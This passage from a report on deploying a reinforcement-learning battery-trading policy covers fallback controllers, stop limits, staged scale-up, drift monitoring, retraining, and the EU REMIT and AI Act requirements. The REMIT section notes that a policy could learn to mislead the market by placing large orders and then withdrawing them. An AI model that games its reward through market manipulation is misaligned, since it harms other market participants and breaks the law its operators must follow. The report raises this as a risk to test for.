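The timing rule is the fallback controller. It takes over the policy's share of the battery if inputs are missing for two quarter-hours, or if the measured charge differs from the calculated charge by more than 5% of capacity. A person has to approve returning control to the policy. Limits like these protect the owner only if they are tight enough on the quantity that matters, which the fallback controller's temperature range in the Darmstadt plant was not. The owner also includes the hours under the fallback controller in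 the trial's result, because leaving them out would make a policy that often needs the fallback look more useful than it is.

The trial ends early if the policy falls €500 behind the rule. With a tenth of the battery, the daily difference between the two has a standard deviation of about €12. A policy exactly as good as the rule would therefore reach the limit in about 1% of 282-day trials. One that did €12 a day worse than the rule would reach it after about six weeks.

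A successful trial at a tenth of full size is weak evidence about price impact at full size. If each MWh moves the price by a fixed amount, the cost of that impact grows with the square of the volume, as shown in the theory section. An impact that costs €0.20 a day in the trial, too little to notice, would cost €20 a day at full size, which is most of the policy's €29 lead. The owner therefore raises the limit in stages, from 0.5 to 1, 2.5 and then 5 MW, and at each stage compares the prices received with those the backtest assumed. The owner stops if the shortfall, extrapolated to full size, would reduce the lead to less than €20.

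### Monitoring and retraining

After launch, the owner continues to calculate what the timing rule would have earned each day. The policy's daily lead over the rule has a standard deviation of about €120 at full size, so its average over 90 days has a standard error of about €13. The owner returns control to the rule if this average falls below zero. If the policy's true lead is still €29 a day, that will happen in about 1% of 90-day periods.

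This trigger is slow, because the policy may have lost money for weeks before the average turns negative. Changes in the inputs are often visible sooner. The owner therefore also orders a review when any of the following happens:

- The typical difference between evening and night prices over a month is outside the range in the training data.
- The battery's measured efficiency or capacity has changed by more than two percentage points.
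- Ten similar batteries have started trading in the market, the number at which the lead fell to €9 in the simulated market.
- The exchange or the system operator changes a rule, such as the length of a trading period.

A review need not lead to retraining. In SustainGym's car-charging task, the data changed greatly, but the policies' results hardly did. The owner first runs the existing policy and the rule on the newest data, and retrains only if the policy's lead over the rule has shrunk below €20.

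The retraining data will probably mix recent live records with simulated runs. Lin and Sun's robot experiments suggest that adding simulated runs helps only if the simulator is fairly accurate. A policy trained on one set of recorded data alone scored 8,376 in the "real" system. Adding runs from a simulator with a 5% error in gravity raised the score to 10,967, while adding runs from one with twice the correct gravity lowered it to 5,228. The model checks therefore come first again. The new policy then goes through the backtest, a short period of shadow operation and a few weeks controlling part of the battery, while the old policy or the rule runs the rest.

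### What EU law requires

EU law requires some of these precautions. In 2024, the EU added Article 5a, on algorithmic trading, to REMIT, its regulation against insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy markets. The amended Article 2 defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes on orders is exempt. The definition has no minimum size and is not limited to machine learning, so it covers the 0.5 MW trial and probably covered the timing rule before it.

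A company that trades in this way has to meet several requirements:

- Its systems must be resilient, have enough capacity and operate within suitable trading limits.
- Its controls must prevent erroneous orders and keep the systems from contributing to a disorderly market.
- It must test its systems fully, monitor them and have arrangements for continuing if they fail.
- It must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that it uses algorithmic trading.
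- It must keep records for five years that are sufficient for the regulator to check compliance.

The regulator may ask for a description of the trading strategy, the limits on the system, the main controls and details of the tests. A company that has recorded its stop rules and test results would already have much of this material, though it may struggle to describe a neural network's strategy. Article 5a does not specify how long a test should last or which methods it should use. *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* introduces an open letter in which ACER explains the duty to notify.

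The law firm Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* describes the risk of an erroneous order as a main reason for the new rules. It cites a November 2023 incident in Finland as an example of the possible consequences, but adds that all such cases up to then appeared to involve human traders.

REMIT also prohibits placing, changing or withdrawing orders in ways that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or prices. A policy trained in a simulated market that reacts to its orders could learn to move the price in its favour by placing a large order and then withdrawing it. The owner should therefore look for such patterns in the simulation, where they do no harm.

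The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas and heat (Bayern Innovativ, *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* changed the definition of a safety component and the dates when these duties apply.

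Under the new definition, a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A policy that only schedules a battery's electricity purchases and sales therefore probably falls outside the high-risk category, provided that separate equipment protects the cells from overheating whatever the policy commands. A policy that keeps grid voltages within safe limits is much more likely to fall inside it. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with practical examples, which it may still update. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the guidelines' route to a high-risk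 classification as narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027. They include quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and technical documentation that allows authorities to assess compliance. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator that retrains a voltage policy every few months will have to decide whether a new version counts as a significant change.
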